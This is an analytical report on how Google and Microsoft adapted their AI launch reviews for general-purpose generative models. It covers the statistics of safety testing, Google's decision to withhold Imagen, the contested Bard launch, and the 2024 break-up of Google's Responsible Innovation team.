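# How large technology companies changed their AI launch reviews for generative models

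## How launch reviews worked for classifiers, and why general-purpose models did not fit

In a launch review, a company assesses a product's risks before release. The reviewers usually come from outside the product team and can approve the product, attach conditions or stop it. Large technology companies began reviewing artificial intelligence this way in the late 2010s. Microsoft set up its programme for high-impact uses in 2017, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), and Google followed in 2018 with a list of AI Principles and a team to apply them. Meta relied on a privacy review. Some reviews end in a sign-off, which means a named person or body must record their approval before the product can launch. Others end in advice, and outsiders often cannot tell which kind a company has.

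Many of the systems that reached these early reviewers had one stated job. The simplest kind is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". A spam filter has only two possible outputs, so a reviewer can list them and ask who suffers when the filter picks the wrong one. Microsoft (2022), in a guide for its product teams, worked through a similar case, a system that scans web content and blocks suspicious sites. A false positive blocks a legitimate site, so users cannot reach it and its owner loses traffic. A false negative lets a malicious site through, which Microsoft thought could be more harmful to minors. A team can measure the rate of each error on a sample of real web pages before launch.

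A generative model produces new text, images, audio or code in response to open-ended requests. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is trained broadly enough to serve many products and uses. Most of the famous models are both, but a generative model can also be narrow. Google Translate, for example, generates new sentences but only translates. Breadth caused more problems for the older reviews than text generation did. From 2022, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had to decide whether to release models that people could use for almost anything.

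### Google's review, step by step

Nearly everything public about how Google's reviews ran before 2023 comes from the company's own yearly reports and blog posts. Six months after announcing the Principles, Google described three review groups. A responsible innovation team, which included user researchers, ethicists, human rights specialists and legal experts, made the initial assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on technology and applications, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. The groups had completed more than 100 reviews by then.

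Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* (2022) describes the sequence of steps. A team starting to build a model, dataset or feature could attend office hours with in-house experts or ask for "ProFair" testing, in which testers try to provoke unfair behaviour from a system. Both were optional, and by Google's wording the review was too, since a team "can request" one before launch. Synced's *A Look at Google's Efforts to Earn Public Trust Through ML Fairness* (2020) records a similar account that Google gave reporters in October 2020. Any employee could ask for a review of a product, research paper or partnership, and product teams decided whether and how to carry out any process under the Principles.

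Reviewers responded to requests and also considered an ongoing pipeline of research papers and product ideas, according to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary. Some parts of the company, including Google Cloud, Health and the hardware division, had their own review bodies, and a Privacy Advisory Council checked all projects for privacy problems, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). But Google appears to have had no general rule requiring a team in Search, for example, to submit its product for an AI Principles review.

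Once a project entered review, reviewers rated its risk. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) defines risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers considered the "inherent" risk, before any safeguards, and matched safeguards to it. They also considered the harm of not launching. Google's example is a tool that helps specialists diagnose disease, where withholding the tool also harms patients. Past decisions served as precedents, roughly as in case law. The accuracy of a rating, though, depends on someone identifying the harm and guessing how often it will happen, which requires knowing what people will do with the product.

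A review could end in approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, or non-approval. Google reports that most projects were approved on the condition that the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. One recurring condition was ProFair testing, so a team that had skipped this optional step could then be required to do it. Another was a data card or model card, a structured document that outsiders can read to learn where a dataset came from or how a model performs.

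When reviewers knew what a technology was for, they could consider publishing a paper separately from releasing its models and code. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes an early case, the review of a research paper on a text-to-speech system that could learn a new voice from little data. The concern was impersonation. Reviewers judged that the method needed better recordings than an impostor could gather from the internet, and that listeners could still tell the samples from the real speakers. They cleared the paper for publication, but Google decided not to release the models or the code for making new ones from arbitrary recordings.

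The best-documented refusal involved credit scoring. In 2019, a Google Cloud committee decided that a product for judging creditworthiness could disadvantage people by gender or race if it were built with the data and techniques of the day. The committee reaffirmed that decision in mid-2020. A separate Cloud committee, whose four senior executives all had to agree, then turned down many of the custom credit projects it reviewed. Google reports that Cloud eventually paused all such work.

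New applications that might affect several product areas went to the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior executives from Google's research, product and business sides. The council made the final decision and set policies across product areas. In 2018 it backed a Google Cloud proposal not to offer a general-purpose face recognition API (an interface through which other firms' software can call a service) and advised the team to work on narrow products. Some years later Cloud sought the council's approval for a tightly restricted service that recognises celebrities, then released it. In 2021 the ATRC took up large language models, the general-purpose text models behind today's chatbots. It allowed research to continue cautiously but, for this one class of system, made the previously optional full AI Principles review a requirement before launch.

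Google's accounts differ on who made the final decision in reviews below the ATRC. According to the one-page summary, the reviewers decided. At the 2020 press briefing, Google said the reviewers and the product team decided together, and according to the 2022 report, reviewers "provide launch guidance". If they provided only guidance, many of these reviews had no sign-off in the strict sense.

Microsoft relied less on volunteers. Its Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022), published in June of that year, requires an impact assessment for every AI system. The product team fills in a form stating the intended use, the people affected, the possible harms and the planned safeguards, and must secure the required approvals before development starts. Microsoft also has a sensitive-use escalation rule, which sends a project to a specialist panel when its use could seriously affect people's rights,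 safety or life chances. Microsoft says employees "must report" such uses.

### A dataset that reviewers could check

The review of a translation dataset shows how Google's method worked on a manageable problem. Spanish often drops the subject of a sentence, so a text may name Marie Curie once and then continue with the equivalent of "Received the Nobel Prize in 1903 and in 1911." Translation systems that handled each sentence alone had to guess the English pronoun and could produce "He received the Nobel Prize." Researchers at Google Translate needed a test for a new model that also used the surrounding sentences. *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation* (Stella, 2021) describes the test they built from Wikipedia biographies.

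*Translated Wikipedia Biographies*, by Austermann, Linch and colleagues, describes a small dataset of 138 entries: 63 about women, 63 about men, and 12 about rock bands and sports teams. Each entry is 8 to 15 sentences long and has professional translations into Spanish and German. The researchers chose one woman and one man for each combination of nine occupations and seven regions of the world. They included the bands and teams to catch models that insert "he" or "she" where neither belongs.

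Google reports that the researchers voluntarily requested a review and fairness testing. Reviewers and testers examined why the team had chosen Wikipedia biographies, which are well written and contain many third-person pronouns. They also looked at the balance between women and men, and at the plan to test non-Western names by including people from 90 nations. They could see that the dataset included no non-binary people, because Wikipedia had too few biographies of them. A diligent reviewer could have read the whole dataset in a day. The reviewers and testers recommended a data card, which the team published with the dataset.

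The measurement was just as narrow. Each biography concerns a person of known gender, so an English translation is right if it has "she" for Marie Curie and wrong if it has "he". The test scores a translation model as if it were a classifier, because only the pronoun counts and it has few possible values. Context-aware models made 67% fewer gender errors on the test than the older sentence-by-sentence models. Stella reports the figure for translation into English, where scoring is easiest. Neither account gives the underlying error rates, so errors may have fallen from 30% to 10% or from 3% to 1%. The 67% describes the new translation model and does not measure what the review contributed, because the review examined the dataset.

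### What changes with a general-purpose model

A review built around intended uses is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Under Microsoft's guide, teams begin an impact assessment by describing the intended use, including who will use the system, for what purpose and in what setting. The guide's worked example is a hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay. It has two intended uses, allocating beds and scheduling nurses' shifts, and the team answers a set of questions about benefits and harms for each. For a platform technology that could serve many settings, Microsoft advised teams to "list one or a few examples". A team can complete the form this way, but the harms it identifies at this stage are those of the examples it chose. Later sections cover unsupported uses and misuse, but only those the team thinks of.

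Google Cloud's committee was likewise able to refuse a credit product only because someone had proposed it. A bank employee can paste an applicant's finances into a chatbot and ask whether to approve credit without submitting a proposal to anyone.

Reviewers cannot list every possible output either. They can count false positives and false negatives only when each input has a right answer, and a request for a poem or for advice about a headache has no single right answer. A bad reply might be false, insulting, dangerous or copied from someone else's work. In its guidance for developers, Google names open-ended output and the many possible downstream uses as the new challenges of large generative models.

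General-purpose models also did not fit because one model could underlie many products. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google researchers, describes foundation models as building blocks and warns that measures of bias in the underlying model may not predict harm in the products built on it. Approving the model therefore does not settle whether those products should be approved, and a flaw in the model can appear in all of them. This was already taking up reviewers' time at Google, where LaMDA, a conversational language model, had gone through eleven separate AI Principles reviews by the time of the 2022 report.

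The model under review also keeps changing. Under Microsoft's 2022 standard, a team had to update its impact assessment at least once a year, when it added an intended use, and before a new release stage. The standard did not require an update for a new version of the underlying model, though it did require continued evaluation after release, at intervals the team set. Small differences between versions can matter. When Robinson and colleagues tested two variants of Google's PaLM 2 model in December 2023, both translated gender correctly at least 98% of the time overall, but one was weakest in Indonesian and the other in Hindi. The researchers found no clear pattern in which languages the systems handled poorly, so a reviewer could not have predicted one variant's weakest language from the other's results.

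That paper redesigned the gender test for foundation models, and it gives an idea of how much reviewers' work had grown. The old biographies were no longer safe to use, because language models may have seen them in training. The replacement has 13 evaluation sets covering 26 languages, with 3,632 examples in all. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 99.1% right overall, but only 66.7% in its worst combination of gender, language and type of passage. NLLB, a model built only for translation, scored lower on both measures, at 98.0% and 28.6%. General-purpose models were therefore not simply worse at the task, but they gave reviewers much more to check. The new test covers only one kind of error in one use, and translation is a small part of what people ask these models to do.

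Reviewers had met general-purpose products before 2022. They narrowed these products when they could, as with face recognition, and otherwise policed them. Google reviewed one such product, Cloud AI Hub, in its first year under the Principles. It was a repository where outside organisations could publish ready-made AI components. Google admitted that it would be difficult to evaluate all the content, and launched the service with special terms, tools for users to rate content, and a promise to remove problematic material. Narrowing is unattractive for a chatbot whose appeal is that it will attempt anything, so reviewers are left to test a sample of its behaviour and monitor it after release.

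### What a clean test can show

Suppose a team sends a model 1,000 test prompts and gets no bad answers. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would give at least one bad answer in more than 95% of such tests, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. The shortcut for this calculation, 3 divided by the number of trials, is called the "rule of three". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests.

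A product that handles 10 million prompts a day could fail on up to 30,000 of them and still be consistent with that clean test, though the real number might be far lower, or zero.

| Test prompts, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day within the bound, at 10 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 57,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 30,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 14,000 |
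| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The 520 in the top row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million answers without a failure, which is three days of the product's entire traffic.

The arithmetic is the same for a spam filter, but 30,000 misfiled emails a day are a known kind of nuisance that a company can decide in advance to accept. Among 30,000 bad answers from a general-purpose model, some may be clumsily worded and others may give instructions for making a poison, for which the tolerable rate is close to zero. Kaur argues that ordinary tests work well for common failures, since 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at the usual 95% standard. They are much less useful for rare failures. When a tester is trying to determine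 whether a model fails at a certain rate or at half that rate, and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure shift the odds between the two by less than a factor of two.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system behave badly before release. Each attempt by a skilled attacker can give more evidence about a model's safety than a prompt from a fixed list, which Kaur illustrates with invented numbers. In the example, an attack campaign would succeed against an unsafe model nine times in ten and against a safe one only one time in ten. If the campaign fails once, that failure is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure from a fixed list that tests for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The campaign loses this advantage if it breaks safe models as often as unsafe ones, so a high success rate for the attackers proves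 little on its own.

A prompt that passes once may also fail the next time, since these models usually choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, a single run disagreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. Even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's choice of words as predictable as possible, about 5.5% of answers were failures in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026).

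The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. If testers write tidy questions in English while users send slang, long documents and forty other languages, the 0.3% is weak evidence about the product, and testing more prompts of the same kind does not make it stronger.

Test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic. To try to close this gap, they measured the probability that each test query would draw out a bad answer, instead of recording a pass or a fail. They then extrapolated from the riskiest queries in the sample to the riskiest that a much larger set would contain. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of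 ten of the true value. That is a real gain, but going from a test set to a public launch is a far bigger jump than this hundredfold one. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and a company has no real queries before launch. Jones and colleagues suggest data from a beta test as a partial fix, but then some of the evidence for a launch decision would be unavailable until part of the public was already using the product.

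## Google withholds Imagen and launches Bard, 2022 to 2023

In 2022, Google's reviewers examined Imagen and Parti, two models that generate images from written descriptions, and the company decided not to release Imagen to the public. Less than a year after that decision, in March 2023, it opened its Bard chatbot to people in the United States and Britain, although two of its reviewers had reportedly advised against the launch. Both Imagen and Bard went through the AI Principles review.

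Google described its decision to withhold Imagen in its 2022 progress report, as a case study of its review process. Journalists reconstructed the Bard decision from leaked documents and interviews with staff, most of whom spoke anonymously and many of whom were unhappy with the outcome. Google's account probably leaves out arguments inside the company, and the press accounts probably overrepresent employees who lost such arguments.

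### A face filter for Imagen

Reviewers worried that people would use the image models to make deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), pornography, violent scenes and harmful stereotypes. Google therefore blocked all images of people at first, even in employee-only tests. Google reports that the testers were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could already depict people. Researchers then looked for a safe way to allow at least some of these images.

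Google's researchers generated 20,000 synthetic images of faces to test whether an existing face classifier could identify photorealistic ones. Google reported that the classifier "works well even on generated imagery". The researchers then loosened the rule on images of people, allowing them as long as no photorealistic face appeared. This change would allow a cartoon of a doctor, for example, but should still block a fake press photograph of a senator.

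Nobody can list every image that Imagen might produce, but the filter can classify each one as it appears, and testers can count its mistakes on a sample before launch. Google also screened prompts for words and phrases that broke its content policies, and had product experts attack the system to find gaps.

The filter's accuracy is harder to judge because Google gave no error rates. Even if the classifier had caught all 20,000 photorealistic faces in a test, by the rule of three it could still miss up to 0.015% of such faces. If users tried to make a million of them a day, as many as 150 could get through. That assumes users' images resemble the test images, but someone determined to make a deepfake will look for the kind that the classifier misses. A classifier can also mistake paintings for photographs and block harmless pictures.

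Google's early tests found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. A classifier that checks one image at a time cannot correct this kind of bias. If, for example, 95 of every 100 images of an engineer showed a man, each image would be unobjectionable on its own. To correct the proportions, Google would have to change the model, its training data or the prompts that reach it. Google found similar biases in images of activities, events and objects, so banning all images of people would not have solved the problem.

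Google cited the risk of harmful stereotypes as a reason not to release Imagen "without further safeguards in place". It noted that researchers had done less work on measuring social bias in image generators than in systems that label images. Researchers can use classifiers to count men and women across thousands of images, but someone must still decide what the right proportions are. Reviewers therefore had no established standard. Imagen was also worse at drawing people, and human raters preferred its images significantly more often when they contained no people. This weakness probably made the model easier to withhold.

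A filter also needs a good classifier, and Google did not always have one. In *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times, Grant (2023) described an internal Google comparison of tools for detecting hateful, toxic, sexual or violent content. Google's tools did worse in every category than the results OpenAI reported for its own, and they were less accurate than people. Faces are fairly easy to detect by comparison. A chatbot's worst answers might be subtle insults or confident falsehoods, and no classifier can reliably recognise a falsehood from its wording alone.

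### Why LaMDA stayed inside Google

Google had a chatbot years before Bard. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started it as a side project called Meena, and the team renamed it LaMDA after another engineer, Noam Shazeer, joined. The team wanted to release Meena, even if only in a limited form. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the Wall Street Journal that Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. Fox Business republished the report as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

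De Freitas and Shazeer also asked Google to give outside researchers access, build the chatbot into Google Assistant and offer a public demonstration. People who heard these discussions told the Journal that executives repeatedly turned them down. Both engineers left in late 2021 to start their own chatbot company. A Google spokesman said that the company had reviewed the chatbot many times and barred wider releases "for various reasons", and that a research prototype is very different from a product that is safe to use every day.

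Google let some outsiders try LaMDA in 2022 through AI Test Kitchen, an app for experimental products. The company said it was concerned about fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in software. That year it fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said Google had considered a release at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea once his claims caused controversy inside the company, though he is the only source for this account.

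Google and the US Justice Department agree that Google held the chatbot back, but they disagree about why. At the government's antitrust trial against Google in October 2023, Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search, testified that it was "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users, because of concerns about accuracy and toxicity. The Justice Department argued that Google was protecting its search monopoly, and pointed to how quickly it released AI tools once Microsoft began competing with it. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, note that the department needed to show harm to consumers, which a deliberate delay would have helped it do. Google had just as strong a reason to describe the delay as caution.

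Statements from before ChatGPT are more useful, because Google did not yet have to explain why it was behind. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes an interview with Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, from about four weeks before OpenAI released its chatbot. Ghahramani asked whether people should be able to produce such material in bulk without controls, and answered "no, not at this stage". Current and former employees told the Journal that another motive was executives' fear for Google's reputation and its search advertising.

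These motives are hard to separate, because a chatbot that invents facts can both mislead users and damage a search company. Google's later change of course shows that it would set aside its objections under pressure, but not which objection had mattered most.

### The code red and the "Green Lane"

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Less than two weeks later, the Advanced Technology Review Council met to discuss Google's AI plans, according to company slides that the New York Times reviewed. Grant reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had declared a "code red". Pichai denied this in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (Newton and Roose, 2023), saying, "I did not issue a code red." He acknowledged that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase, as Search Engine Journal also reported, and confirmed that he was pressing teams to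 move quickly.

The slides described a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. Google also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to find ways for development teams to review their own work. It intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023. One of those expected in May was Image Generation Studio, a tool for creating and editing images, so Google was planning a public image generator only months after explaining why it had held Imagen back.

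The standard also varied by product, according to the Khaleej Times reprint. For a planned demonstration of search with a chatbot, Google prioritized accuracy, safety and eliminating misinformation. For other products, it would try to reduce toxicity, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks. Google could be sued in all three areas, and they differ from the harms that reviewers had raised about Imagen, although privacy failures also hurt users.

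The Green Lane is fairly well documented, since a newspaper saw a company presentation describing it. In reply, Google spokesperson Lily Lin did not address it and said that Google was still testing its AI to make sure it was "helpful and safe". The slides can show only what Google set up or planned, not how much time the fast track saved, and the press reports do not say whether Bard went through it.

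A recording of Jen Gennai, the director of Responsible Innovation, is further evidence of pressure. Her team handled central AI Principles reviews, and she told them about a meeting between Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, and the executives on the review council. By her account, Walker called AI releases "the company priority" and told the executives to fast-track projects, though some of them said they would maintain safety standards. The New York Times reviewed the recording for an article that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The recording is good evidence of what Gennai told her staff, but only second-hand evidence of what Walker said.

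Google sounded more cautious in public. In December, James Manyika, a senior vice president, told a conference that AI came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

That same month, Gennai called her team together and suggested that faster releases might require compromises. This account comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Child safety still required a score of 100%, but Gennai said fairness might not have to reach 99%, and "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch.

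Bloomberg did not explain what the percentage measured. If it was the share of test cases a product passed, lowering the bar from 99% to between 80% and 85% would allow 15 to 20 times as many failures. If it was the share of items ticked on a checklist, the effect could be much larger or smaller. Gennai, who headed the review team, was talking about product launches in general, and Bard's score is not public. Her remarks show that she was prepared to accept a lower standard, but not that Bard fell below the old one.

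### The decision to launch Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, calling it an "experimental conversational A.I. service", according to Fortune (2023). A promotional clip showed the chatbot making a factual error, and Google's market value fell by about $100 billion. Later that month, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message group and wrote, "please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong, according to Bloomberg.

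Employees who tested Bard before launch reported more serious problems. One called it "a pathological liar" in an internal discussion, screenshots of which Bloomberg saw. Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. These examples don't show how often Bard failed. Other staff told Bloomberg that Google had run enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

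In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation. They recommended blocking the launch because they thought Bard was not ready despite its safeguards, two people familiar with the process told the New York Times. Gennai then changed the document. According to the same two people, she removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg, also citing people familiar with the matter, reported that she "overruled" an evaluation that found Bard could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

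Gennai told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should proceed, because it was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. She said the group approved "a limited experimental launch" with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

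Gennai's own statements establish that her team evaluated Bard, that she altered the evaluation, that senior leaders approved the launch, and that she did not think the reviewers had a say in whether it went ahead. Only unnamed people say that the reviewers recommended blocking Bard and that she removed the recommendation. Her explanation that reviewers were not supposed to decide on the launch makes the first claim more likely, since she would have had less reason to say this if they had not tried to decide.

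Sending the decision to executives was consistent with Google's published process, in which senior executives decide cases that might affect several products. Google planned to put the technology behind Bard into several, including search. It is less clear what the executives read. Gennai could have both added risks and softened the descriptions of existing ones, so the two accounts of her edits are partly compatible. If she removed the recommendation and nobody told the executives, they approved the launch without knowing that the specialists had advised against it. Comparing the two versions of the document would settle most of these questions, but the press reports quote neither version.

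A year later, Fox Business' *Former Google employee* reported a similar account from an unnamed former employee it described as high-level. The person said that the reviewers had judged the chatbot unsafe and that Gennai edited their responses before sending them to leadership. The person also said that some employees had wanted to examine the data behind Bard after worrying early results, but that Google refused because it was losing to ChatGPT. Gennai's defence was that Bard was a preview product and that demonstrations did not usually go through the same review steps. Google called these "old claims" from one former employee and said they gave an inaccurate picture of how it launches AI products. The account adds little independent support for the claim about the edits, because the source could be one of the people who spoke to reporters in 2023.

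The same person described a disorganised process. Requests for review came through an online form, reviews had no deadline unless a team said it was about to launch, and some reviewers had no technical background. Reviewers could ask a product team to run tests, but the team could refuse. Two employees had already told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were "almost entirely voluntary", apart from Google Cloud's. Research papers were another exception, and Gennai's team had to review AI research on subjects such as biometrics or children.

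That broadly matches Google's own accounts of its reviews, but it does not explain the Bard launch. Large language models had been an exception since 2021. Google did review Bard, but according to Gennai, the reviewers lacked the authority to stop it.

At the antitrust trial, a government lawyer suggested that Google had rushed Bard out in response to Microsoft. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president of search, denied this but acknowledged Bard's wrong answer at its unveiling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023). Verdict reported that she also said such mistakes were why Google had been "hesitant to put it forward". The technology was still making those mistakes in March 2023, so improved accuracy can explain only part of Google's change of mind.

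### Whether the experiment was a safeguard

Google launched Bard with limits. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google vice presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) announced that people in the US and Britain could sign up, that Google would cap the length of conversations, and that Bard would run on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA. They admitted that Bard could state falsehoods with confidence, and included an example of it getting a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Users saw a pop-up warning that Bard was an experiment and would not always be right.

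Some of these limits addressed known failures. Language models are more likely to behave strangely in long conversations, as users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had found the month before. Bard also refused to give medical advice, offered several drafts of each answer and had a button for checking claims in Google Search, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint from MIT Technology Review. A launch review could reasonably have imposed conditions like these. The gradual release also gave Google a sample of what the public would ask, which it could not get from internal tests.

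A waiting list reduces the number of people who see bad answers, such as dangerous diving advice, but doesn't make the answers more accurate. The warnings were meant to make users check what they read. Microsoft's *Google Bard*, a note in its guidance on designing AI products, says that a disclaimer like Bard's could reduce overreliance, but that such measures can also backfire and need testing with real users. Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, told employees before the launch that "Bard is not search", but conceded that "we can't stop users from trying to use it like search", according to Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*.

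Google also began to loosen the limits quickly. Pichai said on a podcast released ten days after the launch that Google had started with one of its smaller models because it wanted to be sure it could handle a more capable one. He said Bard would move to more capable models "pretty soon", perhaps by the time the episode came out. In a May post about taking Bard to more countries, Hsiao (2023) still called it "our experiment". Ghahramani had said that Google would expand access based on user feedback, but the launch announcement did not include an error rate that Bard had to reach first or a result that would end the experiment.

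Google called Bard an "experiment" in its first announcement in February, before the reviewers' March evaluation, and Pichai told staff on 2 March that the company would do so again at launch. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided, after the code red, that the public might forgive flawed products if the company called them "experiments". Google later said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates about the risks. Earlier debates may well have led it to do so, but the March evaluation cannot have been the origin of the label.

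After the launch, Google answered complaints about Bard by describing it as early or experimental. Two weeks after the launch, Fortune (2023) reported on an outside test of false narratives in which Bard went along with the prompt in 96 cases. Only 18 of those answers signaled that the claim was disputed or included contrary information. Google replied that Bard followed safety guardrails but was at an early stage and could give "inaccurate or inappropriate" answers. When The American Prospect asked about answers Bard had given on Google's own business, a spokesperson said that all large language models make things up and that "Bard is an experiment". Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, called the "experiment" label "a PR trick" for reaching millions of people while avoiding accountability. Google had forced her out in 2021, so she was hardly neutral, but the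 company's replies fit part of her description.

The conversation cap, the small model and the waiting list were real safeguards, though modest and mostly temporary. But calling Bard an experiment let Google avoid its standard for launches, at least if Gennai described the rules correctly, because it took the launch decision away from the people who had assessed Bard's risks. Without that label, senior leaders might still have approved the launch, but they would have had to overrule a written recommendation, which is harder to do quietly.

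Google made a similar argument in 2025 about Gemma, its family of small models that developers can download and adapt. After Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her, Google replied that such models "are not designed to be factual assistants", according to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025). Blackburn answered that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not produce the allegation when asked the same question, and argued that Google had therefore released Gemma without safeguards it already knew how to build. Comparing the two models on one question is weak evidence for that, because Gemini is larger and may know more.

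## Google reorganises its reviewers and standardises launch requirements, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, ten months after Bard opened to the public, Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team, whose members had reportedly advised against launching Bard. Jen Gennai left her post as the team's director, and most of her staff went to another department. Google moved other responsibility staff in April 2024 and planned a further move for September 2026. Between those two dates, it set standard requirements for AI launches and dropped a list of applications it had promised never to build.

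### Where the reviewers sat

Gennai set up the team in 2018, according to Google's staff profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In 2022 Google moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of the global affairs division. A compliance office is separate from the product teams, so product managers who want to launch do not decide the reviewers' pay or promotion. But Kent Walker, the head of global affairs, had reportedly pressed for faster AI releases. The Bard decision also suggests that the move had not given reviewers the power to stop a launch.

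WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* made the break-up public, based on accounts from employees who spoke anonymously. Google confirmed the main facts. Its spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said that 90% of the team had moved to trust and safety and 10% would stay, which left roughly three of about 30 people in the old office. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Gennai's online profile now listed her as an AI ethics and compliance adviser, which the employees took as a sign that she would soon leave. According to OODA Loop's digest of the story, which has the same title, some employees doubted that Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, and a spokesperson replied that the team's work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

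The trust and safety team, which fights abuse of Google's services, is also part of global affairs, so the reviewers did not move further from the company's lobbyists or closer to its engineers. Their new colleagues, however, wrote rules about content and enforced them on a very large scale. People who do that work know a lot about how users misuse a product after release, which earlier reviewers often had to guess, but they have less reason to ask whether Google should build the product at all. The move probably made reviewers better at attaching conditions to a launch, but nothing in Google's explanation suggests that it made them better able to delay one.

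Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had its own council to review the most advanced models, according to the WIRED article. The central team had therefore never been the only check on those models.

### More than 500 reviews

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) gives the last detailed figures from before the break-up. Google more than doubled its AI Principles reviews that year, to more than 500. Most concerned plans to put generative models into products, services and features. Google also said that it now reviewed all generative AI projects, whereas the earlier requirement had covered only large language models.

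Google added that it released generative products to the public "only after they have incorporated recommended or conditional mitigations". If that was accurate, product teams could no longer treat reviewers' recommendations as optional.

The total of 500 reviews is hard to interpret, partly because Google doesn't define a review. Confirming that a new feature uses an approved filter may count the same as three months of debate about deepfakes. If Gennai's 30 people had handled all 500 reviews, with three people on each, each person would have worked on about 50 a year, or one a week. The true load was probably lighter, because Google Cloud and some other product areas had their own reviewers.

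The report also gives no number for refusals, delays or cases in which executives overruled the reviewers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell, for example, whether 500 reviews led to 50 refusals or to none, outcomes that would reflect very different processes. Even a count of refusals could understate the reviews' effect, because a team that expects a refusal may redesign its product or never submit it.

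Google gives the example of Universal Dubbing, a service that translates a video and alters the speaker's lips to match. The same technique could produce convincing deepfakes. Reviewers approved the service for research and education after a study with the University of Arizona found that dubbed videos helped non-native speakers learn English faster, and Google let only authorised partners use it.

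Another case concerned photorealistic images of people, the category that Google had blocked when it withheld Imagen. Reviewers now weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses and creators who need pictures. They agreed to make the technology available with strict testing, classifiers and filters.

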